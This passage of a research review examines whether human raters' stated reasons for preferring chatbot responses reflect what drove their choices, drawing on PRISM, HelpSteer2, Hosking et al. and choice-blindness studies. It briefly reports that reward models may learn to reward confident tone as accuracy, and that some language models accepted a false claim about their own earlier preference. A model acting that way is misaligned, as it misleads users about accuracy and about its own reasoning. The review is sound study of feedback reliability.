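Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore tried a second measure based on perceived attributes, the qualities that raters report seeing in a response. For each of the 21 chatbots, they averaged the ratings that half of the participants had given its winning responses on each of the seven qualities, then tested the averages on the other half. Participants who gave a quality high priority did give higher ratings to chatbots that other people had found strong on it. The average $\gamma$ was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23. A weighted mix of all twelve text features, chosen to predict what people perceived, gave an intermediate value of 0.42.

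This might only mean that some participants were better at recognising good chatbots, since the seven averages are hard to tell apart (they correlate at 0.92 across the 21 chatbots). But when the researchers matched each priority with the average for a different quality, the relationship disappeared (−0.06). When they removed what the seven averages had in common, it shrank to 0.29 but remained significant. People's stated priorities therefore seem to be informative, although more about which chatbots people like than about which features of a text they reward.

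The second measure averages many people's opinions over many responses, which removes a lot of noise, and it covers only responses that somebody had chosen. Some of the difference between 0.09 and 0.93 may come from that averaging.

### Reasons given after the choice

The priorities were general, but PRISM participants also said how important each quality had been to a particular choice. The researchers compared each participant's answers across conversations. For example, they checked whether participants who gave factuality as a stronger reason than usual had also picked a response that was further ahead than usual on the matching text feature.

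Raters' stated reasons were very weakly related to the matching features. A difference of one standard deviation in the matching feature went with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in the stated reason. The same difference in length went with 0.045 standard deviations, whatever the stated reason. Reasons were more strongly related to how raters perceived the responses, with a difference of one standard deviation in the matching perceived attribute going with 0.55 standard deviations in the reason. For example, people who said they chose a response because it was factual had usually also rated it as factual.

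The reasons were fairly specific, so participants weren't simply moving every slider up when they liked a response. With all seven perceived attributes in the regression, each reason was related much more strongly to its own attribute (from 0.20 for safety to 0.58 for presenting several viewpoints) than to the other six, which averaged 0.07 or less.

Still, the 0.55 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two sets of questions were worded almost identically, came one after the other and concerned the same response, so participants may partly have been repeating themselves. They also never rated the losing responses on these qualities, and may have found them just as factual. The study shows that people's reasons agree with their impressions of the winner, but not that those impressions led them to choose it.

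### Requests in participants' own words

In their written comments on each conversation, some participants asked for shorter answers and some for longer or more detailed ones. The researchers searched the comments for such requests and tested whether the requests matched the weight each person gave to length.

Raters' stated reasons did match their choices, in that participants who asked for shorter answers put less weight on length in their ratings. The researchers scored each participant by taking the share of their other conversations that included a request for shorter answers and subtracting the share that included a request for longer ones. Someone who asked for shorter answers in one conversation out of five, and never for longer ones, would score 0.2. The estimated effect is −6.16 points per unit, so this person's weight on length would be about 1.2 points lower than that of someone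 who made no requests. The relationship also held, at −3.50, when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, which participants can't have written to fit their later ratings.

Raters' relative priorities did not detectably improve predictions of how much weight they gave to length. Their absolute ratings of importance helped somewhat, mainly because people who cared more about having their values reflected favored longer responses less, which the researchers had not expected.

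This supports asking about concrete criteria, with some reservations. The search found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, and an independent coder's check suggested that it caught only about a fifth of all such requests. Requests showed no clear relationship with ratings in the same conversation, perhaps because people were complaining about the response they had just chosen. Participants who mentioned length unprompted may also have had unusually strong views about it, so if a form asked everyone, many of the answers might be less informative.

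### Three explanations for the gap

Raters may not know what drives their choices. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that we have limited access to the causes of our judgements and explain them with plausible theories instead. Alternatively, the text features may be bad measures of the qualities that raters name. Or the reasons and the features may both help explain the same choice. A rater may prefer a response because it seems factual, and a simple feature such as length may have helped create that impression.

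In PRISM, only two of the seven stand-ins, those for coherence and for several viewpoints, were clearly related to the quality they were supposed to measure. Numbers and capitalised words had almost no relationship with perceived factuality (0.01).

There is also some evidence for the third explanation. Of the twelve features, length had the strongest relationship with perceived factuality, at 0.09, or 0.16 when the researchers used the chosen response's own length instead of how much longer it was than the others. Lists and headings were associated with perceived helpfulness. A participant who prefers a longer response and calls it "more factual" may therefore be describing a real impression without knowing where it came from, which would also be a failure of self-knowledge, but a limited one.

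Researchers would need to check the facts in the responses to tell poor measurement from a difference in level. If people who say they value accuracy favor responses that are accurate, the text features measured accuracy poorly. A better measure won't close the gap between stated reasons and choices if these people favor responses that only seem accurate. Nobody checked the facts for the PRISM analysis, but an earlier study did so with other responses.

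In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed chatbots to write in different tones. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each response contained factual errors. The researchers checked 300 of the responses more carefully themselves.

| Tone of the responses | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
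|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the most assertive responses, while the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so the differences between tones in the last column could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive responses that neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap. Whether the language was simple or complex had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers counted.

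In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error and a different group give each response an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the first group had noticed them. The researchers also paired some responses with the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers marked these as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt, which looks like a halo effect.

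If our rater picks B and gives accuracy as the reason, these results suggest that B seemed accurate to the rater. The tag is much weaker evidence that B was accurate, and a reward model trained on many such tags might learn to reward a confident tone as if it were accuracy. The chatbots in these experiments date from 2023, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

### Predicting the next choice

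A stated reason could be partly right without helping a developer predict what someone will choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on PRISM by hiding one conversation at a time and predicting which of its responses the participant would rate higher. A model of the average participant was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows the results of adding information about the individual, and of using a better model of the average participant instead.

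| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add requests and similar comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add which chatbots the participant had liked | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add stated priorities, using perceived attributes | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add weights estimated from the participant's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
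| Add reasons from other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Add stated priorities, using text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a better model of the average participant | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The largest gain from personal information, 0.13 points, is about one more correct prediction in 770 pairs. Reasons didn't help at all, even though participants gave similar reasons from one conversation to the next. For a given quality, a person's average in one half of their conversations correlated with their average in the other half at 0.55 to 0.76. This comparison of predictions is the most direct evidence on whether a developer could use reasons to predict choices, but the test wasn't quite fair, because a reason could affect the model's predictions only by changing the weight on a text feature. "Because it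 was factual", for example, could make a difference only through numbers and capitalised words.

Participants' past ratings didn't help either, because there were too few of them. People do seem to differ in how they weigh length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. But participants had a median of only six conversations each. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of those conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Even in simulations where people differed by as much as the researchers had estimated, the correlation for length was only 0.04. By the usual formula for lengthening a test, raising that to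 0.5 would take about 120 conversations per person, 60 in each half.

This also limits what PRISM can show about self-knowledge. Six conversations aren't enough to establish what a participant rewards, so a researcher can't tell whether the participant is wrong about it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a creative writing experiment with more data per person, in which 60 readers described their tastes and then each chose between 100 pairs of short texts. The stated tastes were still of limited use for modelling the choices, so a shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation.

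Choices can also reveal differences between people that nobody asked about. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a separate model of how each reader judges stories. The researchers sorted readers into two groups by the weights in these models, without using any information about the readers' backgrounds. Most readers from general audiences fell into the same group, while literature students were spread across both.

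Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personal information with real users instead of old ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 of PRISM's participants came back and talked to four chatbots at once, without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after training on the choices of all PRISM participants together
- a version that also learned to adapt to each participant's own choices
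- a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions

When participants chose among one response from each of the four models, they picked the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on everyone's choices 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the model with the description 17.7%. Training on choices helped, but adapting to the individual added little, which is consistent with the small gains in the table.

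Some descriptions contained only demographics, while others also summarised the person's stated preferences and past choices. Models given the fuller summaries received an average rating of 59 out of 100, compared with 52 for models given demographics alone and 65 for the individually adapted model. The standard model was about 6 points behind the individually adapted one, so even the fuller summaries brought no obvious benefit.

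Length was again part of the reason. The models with descriptions averaged 262 characters in their first responses, the standard model 306 and the two trained models 355, and every additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being picked by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the models with descriptions no longer did significantly worse than the standard model in participants' choices and rankings, but the individually adapted model still did significantly better.

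Of the returning participants, 92.0% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But when participants both rated and ranked the four conversations in a single session, the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. No account of a person's reasons could perfectly predict choices this inconsistent. Participants found personalisation more acceptable when it relied on their stated preferences or ratings than when a system inferred what they wanted, so people may like being asked even if their answers don't improve the predictions.

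The PRISM evidence has other limits. The responses are short and come from late-2023 models, and crowdworkers rated them in brief sessions. The analysis is observational, so it can't establish that length or anything else caused a higher rating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu planned the main test of stated priorities in advance, but they added the comparison of measures and the analysis of requests later. Those two later results are the most encouraging for anyone who wants to ask raters questions, but they need confirmation on new data.

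### Justifications written under guidelines

PRISM's participants could judge responses by their own preferences. NVIDIA's raters had guidelines that put correctness above formatting, and their reasons look different. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues examined 6,618 of their justifications by counting words related to each quality and by having a language model judge whether each justification discussed that quality.

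| Subject of the justification | Share by word count | Share according to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Length | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Style, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive | Not counted | 5.9% |
| Sycophancy, such as agreeing with the user | Not counted | 1.4% |

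The share of justifications that mention a given quality depends heavily on the method and the exact question. The language model labeled 61.4% of justifications as mentioning correctness or completeness, but only 16.0% as discussing how truthful the responses were. It labeled 63.7% as discussing how informative they were. Many of the raters who seemed to care about correctness may have been praising a fuller answer.

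"Style" here covers tone but not layout or length, so our rater's remark about B's headings wouldn't count towards the 5.9%. The language model classified 13.5% of justifications as discussing how well structured the responses were and 19.7% as discussing how concise they were.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low figures on style and sycophancy to the guidance raters received. That guidance may have changed which responses raters chose, or only the reasons they gave.

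Some evidence suggests that style still influenced raters' choices despite the guidance. The best reward model trained on this dataset often wrongly favored responses with appealing style, which would be surprising if style had almost never swayed the raters. But the model's bias may have come from elsewhere, such as the Llama model that NVIDIA built it on. The guidelines also include formatting, so NVIDIA intended style to have some influence.

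Other evidence suggests that the choices did change. In HelpSteer2, ratings of verbosity barely correlated with helpfulness, whereas length was the strongest predictor in PRISM. The comparison is loose because the datasets have different responses and measure length differently. Telling raters to look up facts should also change some choices directly.

Raters' justifications are unlikely to reveal every influence on their choices. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured whichever response they read last. Raters are unlikely to mention reading order as a reason for their choice.

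Hosking and colleagues partly tested whether directing raters' attention changes their verdicts. One group of crowdworkers checked each response for ten kinds of error before giving an overall score, and another group gave only the score. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely, which the researchers attribute to having the errors in mind. But the same people marked those errors and gave those scores, so a single impression could have shaped both, as in MultiPref. The average score for each source of text moved by at most 0.13 on the five-point scale, though that was enough for the model MPT to overtake Falcon for first place. A better test would give guidelines to a random half of the raters and compare the weights estimated from each group's choices.

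## Are the reasons formed before or after the choice?

Suppose our rater picks the long answer about Venus and writes that it "explains more". The fuller explanation may have led to the choice, or the rater may have liked the answer at a glance and thought of this reason only when filling in the form. The data would look the same either way, so correlations like those from PRISM can't show whether the reason or the choice came first. To study this, psychologists have run experiments in which they knew something about a choice that the chooser did not.

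### Plausible theories instead of memories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

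Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, not by remembering how they made it. A stocking's knit, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. If they are right, stated reasons will be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and an outsider who knows only the outline of the situation will guess the causes as well as the person who made the choice.

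Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions with a long job application. They varied five details, including the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. Readers judged the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their judgements. People who had not read the application guessed these effects.

| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
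|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but people who had not judged anyone also knew what had affected the readers. However, each correlation is based on only five details, and critics have disputed the statistics.

In another of these studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, and those who saw the cold version disliked his accent and mannerisms more. His accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, so this was a halo effect. But the students said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. A rater who likes response B, therefore rates its layout highly, and then tags "layout" as the deciding quality would be making the same mistake.

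Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the causes people named may sometimes have mattered more than the one the researchers varied. The stocking study is also an extreme case because the stockings did not differ in quality. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to observe.

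Newer evidence is more favourable to self-reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, as one might when renting a home, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer each person's method from their choices. The accuracy of the descriptions varied widely, but many were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. The people who chose were also more accurate than informed observers, which Nisbett and Wilson's account does not predict. Rating chatbots may be harder to describe, though, because a rater has to work out how correct each answer is, whereas a tenant can read the rent off a listing.

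### Explaining a choice that nobody made

The stocking study shows that some people gave incomplete reasons, but not which people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who gave a false reason. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, but for three of the 15 pairs used a hidden card to hand over the other one instead. On some trials, the participant then explained the choice.

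Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Adding every swap they picked out afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even then, participants noticed at most 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces at the time.

After the faces were swapped, some explanations mentioned a feature that only the face the participant had rejected had, so they can't have described the original choice. Others still described the face the participant had picked. Independent judges found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. They raise the possibility that people routinely make up their reasons, but describe this as a radical reading.

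The similarity between true and false explanations may matter more for annotation than the 13%, because auditors who grade justifications, as Meta's did, can't identify invented ones by how confident or detailed they sound.

How often people notice a swap also depends on what is swapped. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of swaps between sad ones, counting detections during or after the task. Some people may notice a swap and not say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring participants' pupils.

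### Swapping the responses on preference annotators

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to chatbot responses. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. For ten of these choices, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported.

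Language models then sorted the justifications by which response they described, and Wu reports that all of these classifications also had a manual check.

| What the participant wrote | Justifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fits the swapped response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| A reason that fits the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
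| A reason too general to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant picked a response that traced the name to Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The page then displayed the rejected response, according to which Lucifer is itself a planet that outshines everything in the night sky except the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate and cited the brightness comparison, which was not in the response they had picked.

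This participant evidently made up a reason to fit the page. But among the 111 unnoticed swaps where the reason could fit only one of the responses, 69 of the reasons (62%) fitted the original choice. Those participants remembered something from the first page and wrote it down despite what was now in front of them. Wu treats this as implicit memory of the choice. A simpler possibility is that many of them didn't reread the response, so couldn't notice the swap. Either way, these justifications suggest that raters often have material for a reason before anyone asks for one, although remembering a detail doesn't prove that it decided the choice.

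The page made swaps hard to catch. It had no "A" or "B" label and did not show the other response for comparison. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both in view. Participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred, while a heading presented the displayed text as their choice. Crowdworkers who need good approval ratings also have reason to trust the software or justify whatever it displays. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

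Many of the preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who found two responses about equally good could defend either one without having to make much up.

These results don't show how often raters make up reasons when the page displays their real choice. A participant can have a true reason for choosing one response and still invent another when asked to defend the wrong one. The swap also doesn't make the recorded preference wrong, because the participant has already chosen. Wu separately found that reversing 16% of the labels in HH-RLHF halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for chosen and rejected responses. Halving the gap for a larger model took 33%. The human experiment doesn't show that ordinary annotation produces wrong labels at those rates.

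The results also don't transfer directly to reason tags. A written reason often contains a detail that reveals which response it describes, but a tag such as "correctness" could apply to either. A version of the experiment for tags would have to test whether the swap changes which tag people choose. Suppose people who pick the long answer about Venus usually tag "detail". If they switch to "correctness" when the page displays the short answer, they are choosing the tag to fit the answer displayed. If they still tag "detail", the tag probably comes from the original comparison.

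Language models can have a similar problem. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between responses and explain why, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time when their earlier explanation was still visible. When the first answer contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the rates of three other models also rose significantly. Six models almost always detected the false statement, with or without their earlier reasoning.

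### Choices without a settled preference

A question about why someone prefers a response assumes that they do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotations often don't express a settled preference. They distinguish four kinds of annotation:

- **Non-attitudes:** the person has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
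- **Constructed preferences:** the person forms a view on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.
- **Measurement artefacts:** the answer comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread question.
- **Genuine preferences:** the answer reflects the person's own values or tastes.

One PRISM participant said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions, got the same greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. PRISM's participants also rated up to four responses side by side, so some scores may have changed because the other responses were different.

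If a rater has no preference, any reason they give for the choice must be invented. But if they construct a preference while choosing, a reason can form during the choice and still help to produce it. One participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came first. If so, "it was evasive" might be a true account of the lower rating, even though the participant had no fixed view beforehand.

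Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Leaving out the less consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency doesn't simply average out.

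The filtering result is weaker than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who carefully distinguished mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme could therefore look inconsistent. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. The researchers do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% or compare them with results from a randomly chosen half, which would also change some verdicts. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

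Better evidence comes from pairs of requests that meant the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Inattention could explain some of this, though the researchers report that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

### When to ask for the reason

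Raters who are asked about separate qualities after choosing can make their answers fit the choice, but asking them beforehand can change the choice itself. Hosking and colleagues call this second effect priming, and it would explain why their crowdworkers' overall scores followed the errors more closely after an error check. The researchers also paid more for the error checks, £0.60 per pair compared with £0.30 for overall scores alone.

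Whether priming is a problem depends on the purpose of the ratings. Asking raters about factual errors before they choose helps a company that wants accurate responses, but in a study of what users like, it would replace the users' criteria with the researcher's. Priming also changes what a later tag means. A rater who tags "correctness" after a list of questions about errors may be accurately reporting the reason for their choice, but that reason came from the form's questions.

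HelpSteer2-Preference also asks about separate qualities first. Wu favours a version of this order in which raters state their criteria before they choose. A developer could measure the effect of the order by having a random half of raters choose first and the other half judge the separate qualities first. If both halves choose the same responses equally often, the order probably does little harm. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which set of choices to train on.

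Delay is another problem. Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave inaccurate explanations within seconds or minutes of choosing. PRISM's participants explained their first choice only after the whole conversation, when they might have forgotten the losing responses and credited the winning one with qualities that appeared only in later messages. Their reasons were similar from one conversation to the next, which could mean that they had stable priorities, or that they forgot the details and relied on a general theory of what makes a good response. Community Alignment avoids much of this delay because its participants explained single choices.

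Repeating some items would show how stable the reasons are. To check the stability of preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. A developer could ask for the reason both times. If a rater makes the same choice but gives a different tag, a single tag isn't a dependable record of why they made it. Consistent tags would be more encouraging, although a rater with a fixed but mistaken belief about their own reasons would also give the same tag twice.

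### Testing reasons against a known cause

A more direct test would change one quality of a response and ask raters what decided their choice. With the short and long answers about Venus, researchers could make a second version of the long answer by removing its headings and leaving the text otherwise unchanged. Half of the raters, chosen at random, would compare the short answer with the version that has headings, and the other half would compare it with the plain version. All raters would then pick a reason tag.

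Suppose the long answer wins 70% of the time with headings and 50% without. If headings never put anyone off, they decided the choice for about 20 in every 100 raters. If only 7 in 100 chose the long answer and tagged "layout", the tags would account for about a third of the effect. In a study of word associations, Nisbett and Wilson calculated a similar ratio by dividing the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number it had affected. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across eight words, so people underreported some influences and overreported others.

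Even a ratio of 100% would not prove the tags right, because the 20 people who tagged "layout" might not be the 20 whom the headings swayed. It would help to ask a third group to read both answers and guess what would decide other people's choices. If their guesses matched the tags, the raters might be relying on the same general theories as everyone else.

The test should also include changes that make no difference to raters' choices. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the passage said it had increased the impact. Raters might likewise credit a response's friendly opening or its list of sources when neither affected their choice.

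Hosking and colleagues came close to such a test. They used hidden instructions to make responses more or less assertive, but they didn't ask raters what had decided their scores, and the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Editing finished responses would give better control, though some qualities are hard to change alone. The claim about the Sun can be corrected in a few words, but adding detail usually makes a response longer.

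The test would need many raters. The 20-point effect of the headings would have a margin of error of about 13 points with 100 raters in each half, and about 4 points with 1,000. Raters should also judge each quality separately after they tag. This would show whether headings make an answer seem more accurate and so lead some people to tag "correctness".
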